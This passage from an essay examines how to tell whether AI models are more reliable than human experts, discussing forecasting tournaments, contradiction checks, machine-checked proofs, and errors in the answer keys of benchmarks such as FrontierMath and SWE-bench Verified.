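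Seven of the ten came from hobbyists. Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and the differences in their scores were no larger than chance could explain.

As with training data, it matters which people a model is compared with. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who took part most fully, which put it below the middle of that group. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Cup in which humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. It also reports that a few top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

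An AI's ranking in a single Cup is weak evidence of whether it forecasts better than its rivals, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster has a 55% chance of getting closer to the truth than another on any given question. If the questions were independent, the better forecaster would be ahead on more than half of fifty questions about 71% of the time. With 297 questions, this rises to about 96%.

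People can check a model's answers against outcomes on any subject where the truth comes out later, such as whether a drug works in a trial or a bridge design carries its load. This is less useful for questions about the distant past, questions about what will happen in fifty years, and questions that would need a trial nobody will ever run.

### Contradictions and proofs

A person can find some of a model's mistakes right away, without knowing any of the answers. If a model gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one is wrong. So if a test asks each question in two wordings and the model's answers conflict on 20% of the questions, at least 10% of all its answers are wrong.

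The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 55% chance of not winning, people can tell before the election that it has made a mistake, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

Checking a model's answers for contradictions gives a minimum for its error rate but not a maximum, because a model that repeats a popular myth however the question is worded never contradicts itself. The check also can't show that one model is better than another when both are consistent.

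A proof can establish that an answer is right, and Lean's kernel can check proofs too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers from 1859. According to the newsletter, the proof took up 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Reading the original version at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

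A newsletter is weak evidence for a result this important, so mathematicians who have examined the files need to confirm the claim. With a Lean proof, they would mainly have to review the formal statement and the listed assumptions, which doesn't require being as good at number theory as whatever found the proof.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests use an answer key rather than outcomes or proofs. If people wrote the key, some of it will be wrong. These errors hardly mattered while models were much less accurate than the key.

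Suppose the answer key for a 1,000-question test is wrong on 50 questions (5%). Each question has many possible answers, so a model matches a wrong answer in the key only if it has learned the same mistake. The table compares four models. Any mistakes the first three make are spread evenly across the test, while the fourth gives the key's wrong answer on all 50 questions where the key is wrong.

| Model | Really right | Score on the test | Share of its "wrong" answers that are right |
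|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 70% | 66.5% | 10% |
| Very good | 97% | 92% | 62% |
| Perfect | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Shares the key's mistakes | 93% | 98% | 0% |

If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that never makes a mistake can't score above 95%. A model that shares the key's mistakes can be wrong on 70 questions and still outscore both the perfect model and one that is wrong on only 30. A score above 95% therefore suggests that the model has learned the key's errors, perhaps because the answers were in its training data.

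The last column shows why the problem became visible only recently. When the fairly good model's answer differs from the key, the key is nearly always right, so people have little reason to check the key. The very good model, however, is right in most of the cases where its answer differs from the key.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, shows this on a large scale. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. On 12 June, after people had reviewed them, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

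According to the count on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 research-level problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on that group, though some of the errors may have been less serious.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that scores rose after the answer key was corrected but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if no model had learned the key's mistakes, and the problems had never been published for models to learn from. A faulty key of this kind lowers every good model's score without changing the ranking much.

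The correction also shows how people can use a system that may be better than they are at solving the problems. The reviewing model pointed to a suspected error, and a mathematician then had to confirm it, which usually takes less time than solving the problem from scratch. This process misses any mistake that the model and the original author both made. The new key is more reliable than the old one, but nobody knows by how much.

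Programming benchmarks have the same weakness, although their answer keys are suites of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. This is about the share in the table for the very good model. These flawed problems alone make up at least 16% of the whole set, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

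Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models looked better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the full set. If a model solves a task and says it is confident, but is marked wrong because of a faulty key, it will look overconfident. Some of the overconfidence reported in older studies may therefore have come from errors in the tests.

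### Where models have overtaken their human sources

It is clearest that a model is more reliable than the people it learned from when rules or outcomes decide who is right. A model trained on games by weak chess players was rated about 500 points above the best of them, based on its games against Stockfish. In mathematics, models have produced formal proofs of results that were not in the literature, so on those problems they did better than every author they learned from. But reliability also depends on how often models fail, so to measure it over a class of problems, mathematicians would have to choose the problems in advance and see every attempt.

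Forecasting is a fair test of whether models can be more reliable than people. The best bots forecast better than most people who enter public tournaments, but as of spring 2026 they hadn't caught up with professional forecasters.

The comparison between people and models on long software tasks is possible but incomplete. To complete it, researchers would have to give both the same tasks, time and tools, and count the human failures too. They could also compare consistency by giving human assistants the five repetitions and five rewordings that Rabanser and colleagues used, with enough time between them for people to forget their earlier answers.

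For some questions, nobody can yet tell whether a model is more reliable than experts. If most experts share a mistake, and no outcome, contradiction or proof exposes it, they will mark down a model that avoids it. This applies to much of philosophy, the choice of a research direction, and the treatment of a rare disease with too few patients for a trial. Experts can still ask the model for its evidence and look for a step they can check themselves, as Epoch's reviewers did. If they find one, the question becomes one that people can test.
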